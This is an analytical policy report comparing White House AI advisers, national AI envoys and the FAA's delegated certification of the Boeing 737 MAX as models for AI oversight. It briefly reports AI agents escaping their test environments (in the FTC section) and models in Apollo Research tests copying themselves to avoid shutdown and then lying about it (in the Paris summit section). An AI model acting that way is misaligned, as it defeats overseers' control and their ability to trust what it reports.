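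Wiles was a political strategist with no technical background. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published in December 2026, calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the preceding eight months. But Axios had reported in June that she was not usually involved in AI policy from day to day. Her role may have grown over the summer, or a chief of staff may be able to settle disputes about AI without following the subject closely, because she controls what reaches the president.

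Clayton took office as director of national intelligence on August 3, according to ODNI's *Leadership*, and became AI czar only two months later. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. All four trained as lawyers, though Michael and Kupor made their careers in the technology business, and none has been an AI researcher. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that the Force has no budget and no basis in statute. In this respect it resembles the committee that Nixon disbanded, and a president could end it as easily.

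The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), which would make its report due around the beginning of February 2027. It will also examine how companies report data leaks, hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements to the government's emergency response, according to Clayton's interview with the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026). Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the group might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies, so the most central body of all may recommend leaving regulation to line agencies.

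Trump had said that the Force's leaders would report to him and to Wiles (Gulf News, 2026, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*). Five weeks later, on November 9, her deputy, Stephen Miller, replaced her as chief of staff after the Republicans lost Congress, and she moved to the president's political operation (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). The Information described what followed as a "void" in AI and cyber policy that the White House was trying to fill. The White House already had an AI czar, so the void suggests that much of the coordination had depended on Wiles personally.

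### Decisions the advisers shaped

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the best-documented case. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it put accelerated AI development at the center of national security policy. A presidential order in January 2025 had made Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser jointly responsible for writing the plan, and it appeared under their names. A newsletter from the law firm Mintz, *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025), calls Sacks the plan's lead architect, while *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) gives Krishnan a central role. Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who stayed in government for only a few months, did much of the drafting. The documents show who was responsible for the plan, but they can't show which ideas came from whom, or which of them Trump would have adopted anyway.

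Sacks's part in chip export policy is harder to isolate. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, and in July it reversed the decision. Sacks argued publicly that selling China less advanced chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deny the market to the Chinese firm Huawei. When Congress sought tighter export controls that September, the White House resisted, and Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) singles out Sacks in its account. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

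The policy moved toward Sacks's position. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was lobbying Trump for the same outcome, and Trump had his own reasons to want a deal with China. It isn't obvious whether Sacks's investments stood to gain from the change, because an AI startup that needs scarce chips might prefer that fewer of them go abroad. His interest was clearer in the administration's campaign against state AI laws, because blocking those laws would spare most AI companies some regulation. Congress rejected a moratorium on such laws in July 2025, and in December Trump signed an order that pursued the same aim through federal agencies.

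The strongest evidence that Sacks changed a decision dates from after he left his part-time advisory post. In May 2026, Trump was ready to sign an order that officials had worked on for months, asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models. The Daily Beast reported, citing unnamed officials, that Sacks persuaded Trump to shelve it. Trump signed an order with a voluntary review in June, but the delay came while the administration was already arguing over what to do about Anthropic's most capable models.

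Krishnan's clearest achievement came in May 2026, when, according to Constantin, he helped broker agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The companies would give the government early access to their models, with 30 days to assess them before release. Commerce's testers would carry out the assessments, but someone with Krishnan's industry contacts was well placed to get the companies to agree.

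The June order also gave Wiles, the chief of staff, a role in deciding which frontier models the review would cover, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. The National Cyber Director's office and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which have much of the government's expertise in the subject, only had to be consulted. There was some logic to choosing the Treasury, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been active in talking to companies about these threats. Still, the order gave authority to the people Trump trusted rather than those who knew most about computer security.

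### Speed, authority and recruitment

Speed is an advantage of working near the president. The Super Intelligence Force went from a social media post to setting a deadline for the leading AI companies in about two months, without waiting for a law or a budget. A department would normally need legal authority and a period of public comment before imposing such a requirement. But the White House can also stop a policy quickly, as the shelved order shows, and speed is useful only if someone has already done the technical work.

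The stronger argument for central advisers is their authority. Departments often disagree about AI, and none of them can give orders to the others. In June 2026, according to Axios, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were in open conflict. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Only someone who speaks for the president can end such a dispute. Wiles had some success. She took up Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system and helped reopen talks with the company. But the quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross grew worse while she was the coordinator, so being close to Trump did not guarantee that she could keep the peace between his officials.

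Clayton may be better placed, because his main job is already to get rival intelligence agencies to work together. He can also draw on secret information about foreign AI programs. The disadvantage is that an intelligence chief now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, a point DiMolfetta (2026) touches on in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. A director of national intelligence has little experience of consumer protection or employment, and no obvious reason to prioritize them.

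Central posts may also attract people who would refuse an ordinary government job. Sacks is the best example, since he reportedly turned down a full-time post and might not have come at all on stricter terms. But his expertise was in companies and markets, and he could not have tested a model for dangerous abilities. Some such recruits also don't need special treatment. Kupor, who was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael, who was a senior executive at Uber, both accepted full-time posts that required Senate confirmation and public financial disclosure. The government might therefore have found another investor willing to do Sacks's job full-time, though perhaps not one whom Trump trusted as much.

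### Short tenure and private advice

Advisers who work near the president can stay for years. John Marburger ran OSTP for more than seven years under George W. Bush, and John Holdren for almost eight under Barack Obama. John Gibbons, who had been OTA's longest-serving director, led OSTP for five years under Bill Clinton. Kratsios has already outlasted Sacks and Krishnan. These directors all held a statutory office with a confirmed head and a staff that stays when the head leaves. The AI czars, by contrast, had personal assignments and left little for a successor to take over. Axios reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy was leaving too, which further reduced the administration's technical expertise.

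Yet the stable office has not been the most influential. Trump did not make Kratsios one of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders, although AI is the main scientific question facing the government. In the preceding months, Wiles and Bessent had more say over the response to the most capable models. The 1976 law protected the office's existence, but presidents still choose whose advice to take. Kratsios has kept some control through the planned move of CAISI's leaders, and the center's staff were already reporting informally to a White House office by early November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

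Ferguson's position raises a different conflict from Sacks's. As FTC chairman, he is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. He also helps lead the Force, which is supposed to coordinate with AI companies. He has no known financial stake in the outcome. But a company under investigation may find it hard to refuse even a voluntary request from the Force, and may be reluctant to tell the Force about a problem that FTC investigators could use against it.

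The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't examine most of this advice. Even the advisers' basic positions are unclear. In the spring, White House officials described Michael as one of the "AI hawks" who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, TechCentral.ie reported. In October, Curi placed him with Sacks, among those wary of new regulation. He may have changed his mind, or he may want to keep the models from China without slowing American companies, but no public document shows which. By contrast, when OTA criticized missile defense, readers could find the Pentagon's objections in the same report and judge the reasoning.

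Some confidentiality is necessary, because advisers will be less candid if they expect their words to be published, and some of the material on AI is properly secret. But a president can get private advice and still ask another body for a public assessment. The administration has asked PCAST for a report on the risks of AI, and a 1972 law on advisory committees generally requires such councils to hold open meetings and make their reports available. That law doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the Super Intelligence Force has no comparable duty to publish its report. But PCAST's openness won't remove the concern about outside interests. Sacks is its co-chair, and his firm's investments include the military technology company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile by the Revolving Door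 Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

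## Special envoys for AI and technology

Presidents and prime ministers also appoint envoys to represent them on AI to other governments and AI companies. The head of a testing center can tell a foreign minister what a model does, but can't promise how the president will respond. An envoy can speak for the leader, call a company's chief executive, and get heads of government to attend a summit. Most envoys have a few officials on loan and little or no budget of their own. They have no legal power over companies and don't normally test unreleased models.

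### Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

Denmark created the first national post of this kind in 2017. Its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, said that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries" (The Local, *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*, 2017). He gave the job to Casper Klynge, a career diplomat who was then ambassador to Indonesia. Klynge told Reuters that he was to build direct ties with the companies, promote Danish interests and values, and help the government understand how digital technology was changing (Business Insider, *The worlds first national technology ambassador is heading to Silicon Valley*).

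The foreign ministry treated the post much like an embassy and gave Klynge a small team spread across Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. He still had little bargaining power, because Denmark has only about six million people and the European Union makes most of the European rules that worry large technology companies. He met with skepticism, according to The National's *How Casper Klynge is reinventing diplomacy as the world's first tech ambassador*. It is hard to name a company decision that he changed, but he did help popularize the idea of technology diplomacy. The EU opened its own office in San Francisco in 2022, though its disputes with American companies gave it enough reason to do so without Denmark's example.

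Klynge served for about two and a half years. He left in March 2020 and joined Microsoft the same month, according to The Org's *Casper Klynge*. As the company's vice president for European government affairs, he led a team that dealt with EU institutions, NATO and national governments, according to the OECD's *Casper Klynge*. When he joined, he knew how a European government prepared for talks with companies like Microsoft, and a few weeks earlier his job had been to use that knowledge for Denmark. His move doesn't show that he had favored Microsoft as ambassador.

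The post continued after he left. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard took over in 2020 and was still technology ambassador in 2025. The ministry owned the office and employed its staff, so she didn't have to set up a new one.

### Matt Clifford and the Bletchley summit

Britain first used an AI envoy for a single event. On August 1, 2023, Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, became Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit. His term ended on November 2, the summit's last day, according to *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), a register published by the British science department. He shared the work with Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, and civil servants supported them.

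At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Several companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain launched what is now its AI Security Institute. These are substantial results for three months' work. But Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety in June, before Clifford and Black started, so they mostly filled in the agenda rather than choosing it.

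Most of the technical judgment also came from other people. A government taskforce had already begun hiring AI researchers. A panel led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote the scientific report commissioned at the summit, and about 30 countries came to back it. Clifford's contribution was to get governments and companies to accept a process in which such experts could be heard.

The testing agreement was voluntary, so its value depended on what companies did later. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026. An envoy who obtains a promise from a chief executive has no means of enforcing it three years later.

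### Clifford's return as an adviser

A month after Bletchley, Clifford gave up his job as chief executive of Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he had co-founded, to work on AI there full-time, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI* (2023). In July 2024 a new Labour government brought him back to lead a review of how Britain could benefit from AI. He spent six weeks on it. One critic found it "puzzling" that the man who had run a summit on AI safety was now "basically crafting" the national AI strategy, according to Kobie, in *Who is Matt Clifford?*

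Prime Minister Keir Starmer published the resulting AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, accepted all 50 of its recommendations and appointed Clifford as his adviser for a year. According to the Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*, Clifford was to assemble a team from Downing Street and the science department, and work with the department's AI Opportunities Unit to carry out the plan. In June, about six months into the job, he announced that he was leaving for personal reasons (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*).

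The government accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, but this may partly reflect his knowledge of what ministers wanted to hear, since a reviewer working closely with a government can leave out whatever it would refuse. The government's later actions are better evidence of his influence. The plan proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where data centers would get easier planning permission and access to power. The government created them, and in September 2026, under another prime minister, it still counted them among its achievements. The department's officials could continue this work without Clifford because he had left them a list of specific tasks.

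### Clifford's investments and his job at Anthropic

Clifford's public register listed direct shareholdings in 43 companies but left out some of his other interests. The campaigning newsletter Democracy for Sale reported in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* that he was on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invested in AI, while he was writing the plan. The newsletter later obtained a fuller list through a freedom of information request, which showed that Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies, according to its article *Revealed*.

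Clifford replied that the Hakluyt role was unpaid and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company. He agreed that conflicts of interest needed careful management and said he believed the department's safeguards provided it. It appears that he had told the department about the missing interests and that officials had kept them off the public register, in Entrepreneur First's case because they considered its investments commercially sensitive. If so, the department was more to blame for the secrecy than he was.

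The safeguards were fairly strict, certainly compared with David Sacks's waivers. As adviser, Clifford could not make new investments in AI or change the size of his existing AI holdings without permission. He had to stay out of government purchasing and try to sell his shares in the AI company Faculty for no more than their value when he signed the agreement. He also had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions during the appointment and for ten weeks afterward.

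But these terms came with the January 2025 appointment, after Clifford had finished the plan. A frozen portfolio can also still gain value when policy changes. Clifford argued that AI companies should be allowed to train their systems on copyrighted material, which would help many AI startups. The filmmaker and peer Beeban Kidron complained that the government was listening only to people who would benefit. Many technologists who own no shares hold the same view as Clifford, and he may well have held it without his investments. But outsiders can't tell whether he would have, so the government would have done better to ask someone without such investments to review the proposals that affected his.

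Questions about conflicts of interest arose again in 2026, when Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). At the time he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, including work on AI. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament in a letter that officials learned of the job on July 31 and agreed in August that Clifford could keep the ARIA post if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The new job became public on September 2.

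Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) that holding both positions created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided on September 6 to leave ARIA. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports him saying that he didn't want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until November 6 while ministers looked for a successor, and the government ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

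Clifford had left the adviser post more than a year before he joined Anthropic, a much longer gap than Klynge's. Still, both men had represented a government in its dealings with technology companies, and both then went to work for a technology company, representing it to governments. This is a particular weakness of the envoy's job, because an envoy who leaves for industry takes contacts and an understanding of how ministers think, much of it acquired at public expense. A tester who leaves takes technical skills, which he or she may well have had before joining the government.

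### Anne Bouverot and the Paris summit

In March 2024 President Emmanuel Macron asked Anne Bouverot to organize the next in-person summit, scheduled for February 2025, according to AFNU (2025). The position was unpaid. Bouverot had earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s and later ran the mobile operators' trade association and a facial recognition company. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, she also advises technology companies. This work raises the same question as Clifford's portfolio, though it doesn't show that any of the companies gained from the summit.

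France renamed the event from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". Bouverot explained that talk of safety tended to focus on risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. From the summer of 2024, five contact groups prepared five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety became part of one theme. The agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, and Bouverot said, "There's no evidence of that risk today."

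That was too strong. In December 2024 the testing organization Apollo Research had reported that leading models, faced with a fictional threat of shutdown, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. The attempts failed and the scenarios were artificial, so they did not show that a model could really escape, but they were evidence of the risk. Bengio was warning before the summit that nobody could dismiss it as science fiction. Bouverot could reasonably have said that the risk was distant or that other problems deserved more time. Her doctorate gave her real expertise, but it was 30 years old, and she had spent most of the years since in telecommunications and management.

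Her influence on the agenda is less certain. She said the organizers were following a change in the global discussion, not causing it. France also had a leading AI company, Mistral, and had lobbied to soften the EU's AI law, so Macron would probably have wanted a similar summit whoever the envoy was.

Five days before the Paris AI summit opened, Bouverot told a parliamentary committee to expect two new initiatives, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). One was a foundation to support public datasets and open-source tools, for which the committee's chair mentioned €2.5 billion over five years. The other was a coalition to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact. Both went ahead, though the foundation, called Current AI, started with about $400 million in commitments. The diplomatic results were mixed. Around 60 countries signed the final declaration, but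 the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, whom an envoy may have persuaded to attend, used his speech to warn against too much regulation.

Bouverot's post outlasted the summit, unlike Clifford's first. Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* still lists her as the president's special envoy for AI in 2026. She also co-chairs France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, according to the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique's *Trombinoscope*. Macron must leave office in May 2027, and his successor can appoint someone else or no one. The foundation is more likely to last because it has its own money and backers in several countries.

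### The US State Department's envoy

The State Department announced a special envoy for critical and emerging technology in 2021 and opened the office in January 2023. The envoy's job was to coordinate American diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Seth Center, a historian who had worked at the National Security Council and the Special Competitive Studies Project, led the small office, first as deputy and then as acting envoy. The department already had a much larger bureau for digital policy under a Senate-confirmed ambassador, so foreign officials had two offices to contact.

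Center's most visible assignment came in May 2024, when he and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American delegation to Geneva for the first official talks between the United States and China devoted to AI. The two sides issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva meeting may have helped, but other officials had also been discussing nuclear weapons and AI with China, so crediting the agreement to the envoy would overstate his role.

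The Trump administration reorganized the State Department in 2025. By the end of that year Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, had become the department's most prominent official on AI. He led Pax Silica, an agreement with allied countries on supply chains for chips and AI. Helberg has the staff of several bureaus to support him, which Center did not. None of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders came from the State Department.

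### A technical expert beside the prime minister

Britain's next AI adviser, Jade Leung, is the best example of an envoy who exercised technical judgment herself rather than only organizing the work of others. She advised the prime minister while serving as the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. She had helped to build the institute's research program, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers tend to praise departing colleagues generously, but an agreement with a foreign government is the kind of result one would expect from an envoy.

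Leung could supply technical judgment largely because she had kept her job at the institute, where colleagues were testing models. If she had worked only in Downing Street, she would have depended on their reports like anyone else, and her own knowledge would soon have been out of date. Her case is therefore better evidence for giving envoys a second post in an agency than for giving them technical work of their own.

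Leung's departure was more disruptive because she held two posts. She stepped back from both at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, so the prime minister lost his adviser and the institute lost its chief technology officer at the same time. Three weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still looking for a new adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). Leung remained available as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Burnham had created in July. The taskforce's chair, the scientist Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

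Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former head of the German software company SAP, is to advise the European Commission on AI, according to Computerworld's *Danske Jim Hagemann Snabe, der er tidligere global topchef for SAP* (2026). He knows how large companies buy and use software, which should help if the Commission wants European industry to adopt AI faster. The Commission would still have to ask people who have tested a new model whether it is dangerous.

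## Aircraft certification at the Federal Aviation Administration

Unlike most envoys and White House advisers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, employs its own engineers and test pilots and can keep a product off the market. No American manufacturer can deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. In March 2017 the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

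The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had already made many of the same criticisms of the FAA.

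### How the FAA delegates certification

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let company employees do some of its certification work. The manufacturer first proposes how it will show that an aircraft meets each safety rule. FAA staff then decide which checks to keep and which to delegate to a unit inside the company. At Boeing, the unit's members, called authorized representatives, examined and approved designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing still paid and supervised them. Finally, the FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the certificate.

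The FAA is supposed to reserve anything new or critical to safety for its own staff. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation on this scale was not unusual. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

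The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers mainly because the agency is small. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives. To replace them, the FAA would have to hire hundreds of specialists on government pay, many of them in Seattle, where it would compete with Boeing and technology companies for the same people. Boeing's engineers also know their own aircraft better than any outsider could, and regulators in other countries delegate work to manufacturers for the same reason.

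The current version of the system took full effect in 2009 and made the representatives less independent. Before then, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing chose the representatives, and its managers and advisers handled most communication with the FAA. The agency's engineers had fewer questions to answer, but they also heard less. In a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

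### How MCAS passed through the system

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. The software lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

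In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, and several authorized representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

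The following year, Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so the employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing later pointed out that the team had kept the name MCAS, but according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

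Some representatives did raise the right concerns. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could wrongly trigger MCAS, and in 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, with only minor changes to the software, and nobody told the FAA about them. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, these two weaknesses were the first safety issues it listed.

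In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. The office overseeing Boeing didn't know either, because Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual.

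This is a fairly pure case of information capture. The officials who let Boeing drop MCAS from the manual based their decision on an outdated version of the system. The international reviewers concluded that the FAA was too little involved and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

Part of the cause lay within the FAA. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because they had taken part in the test flights, but they didn't tell the agency's other offices. The FAA had also originally kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. More disclosure by Boeing would have helped only if someone at the FAA had been responsible for combining the information.

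### When managers overruled their engineers

In other disputes, the FAA's engineers had the information they needed, but managers overruled them. One concerned the MAX's rudder cable. If an engine breaks apart, the fragments can cut through an aircraft's controls, as happened in a 1989 crash in Iowa that killed 112 people. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to satisfy the rule on engine failures without redesigning the cable. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree. An expert panel found in January 2017 that the managers' approach fell below the minimum level of safety, and a review board supported the panel. At least 18 FAA officials objected, 13 of them technical experts. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its procedures, and the MAX received its certificate two months later.

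Another dispute concerned lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. The plane's wings contain fuel and are made largely of carbon fiber, which conducts electricity poorly. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to disperse the current from a lightning strike, but it then built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA's Boeing office rejected the new design. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. But an FAA official suspected that Boeing had built the wings early so that a refusal would look too expensive.

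Managers are entitled to overrule engineers, who may ask for precautions that aren't worth their cost. Neither the cable nor the missing foil caused the MAX crashes. But the engineers were right in at least one earlier case. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague proposed putting the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container, and that managers instead left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit. After two batteries caught fire or gave off smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required such a container.

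These decisions are stronger evidence of capture than the gaps in the FAA's knowledge of MCAS, but investigators went looking for them, so they are not a random sample. In an FAA survey in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

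Bahrami's career also raises suspicion. He managed the FAA directorate that certified the 787, left in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing, and returned to the agency in July 2017, after it had certified the MAX. He played no part in the MAX's certification. Statistical research is needed to show whether such moves change decisions, because a single career can't.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

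On November 7, 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the stabilizer moved on its own. In early December, its analysts estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over roughly 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly despite having the directive's instructions.

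The MAX kept flying because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and relied on pilots to prevent another accident until then. According to Aerospace America, FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended this decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. Boeing also said the FAA had agreed that the interim measures were enough (TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*).

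The decision looks less reckless given that fewer than 400 MAXs were in service by March 2019. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the analysts' figures imply only a few percent chance of another crash before July. That is very high for an airliner, but officials might understandably have tolerated it for a few months. The assumption about pilots was much harder to defend, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had failed to respond in time. The FAA apparently hadn't been told, so the calculation meant to correct for poor information from certification relied on that same poor information.

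Even so, the estimate was good enough to show that the aircraft needed a permanent fix, which the FAA had already decided to require. It did not persuade the agency to ground the fleet. The analysts presented the estimate to a review board in Seattle on December 11, but Bahrami said he was unfamiliar with the details, and the FAA wouldn't tell the committee which senior officials had known about it. The agency's leaders may have considered the warning and accepted the risk, or they may never have seen the estimate. Better analysis might have changed the decision in the first case, but in the second the analysts needed someone to bring their work to the leadership.

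After the second crash, on March 10, 2019, China, several European countries and others grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA said on March 12 that it had no basis for grounding the plane. The next morning Boeing executives showed Bahrami evidence from the wreckage and flight data that suggested the two crashes were similar, and he recommended grounding the fleet. The FAA was still relying partly on Boeing for evidence, though new satellite data also influenced the decision.

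In 2022 a National Academies panel recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method of estimating risk. The agency declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### The 2020 law and delegation since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees but gave the agency more control over them. The FAA must now approve their appointments and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly, and companies face penalties for interfering with these employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that, like MCAS, can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's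 assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a critical design feature.

These provisions address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but they haven't ended the pressure on Boeing's representatives. A panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation without eliminating them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly for an incident after the law took effect. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This probably means both that the problem persists and that the FAA now hears about it.

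The FAA has also taken back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the aircraft. The panel's bolts were missing, which was a failure of manufacturing and inspection more than of design approval. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to do delegated work for three years from June 2025. In September 2025, two weeks after proposing to fine Boeing, it let the company resume issuing final certificates for some MAXs and 787s, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

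### The case for delegation

Flying became much safer while manufacturers were doing much of the FAA's work. After the crashes, the agency testified in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94 percent since 1997. American airlines had lost one passenger to an accident in ten years and more than 90 million flights. That record would have been unlikely if the system had routinely let manufacturers approve dangerous designs.

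The figures leave out the two MAX crashes because both happened abroad, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Better engines, training and collision-warning equipment also explain some of the improvement, much of which came before the 2009 changes that put company managers between the representatives and the agency. The record is therefore a good argument for delegation in general but a weaker one for the version Boeing used. It also suggests that abolishing delegation could be dangerous if the FAA's few engineers had to spend their time on thousands of routine checks.

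### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation regulators have decades of experience with tests, and crash investigators can usually recover a flight recorder. Even with these advantages, the FAA's Boeing office wrote in a February 2019 draft review that it had found no violations in Boeing's work on MCAS. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are much newer, and no US law requires a frontier model to be certified as safe before release. A company employee with delegated authority over AI would have few settled rules to apply, so a finding of compliance would be even weaker evidence of safety.

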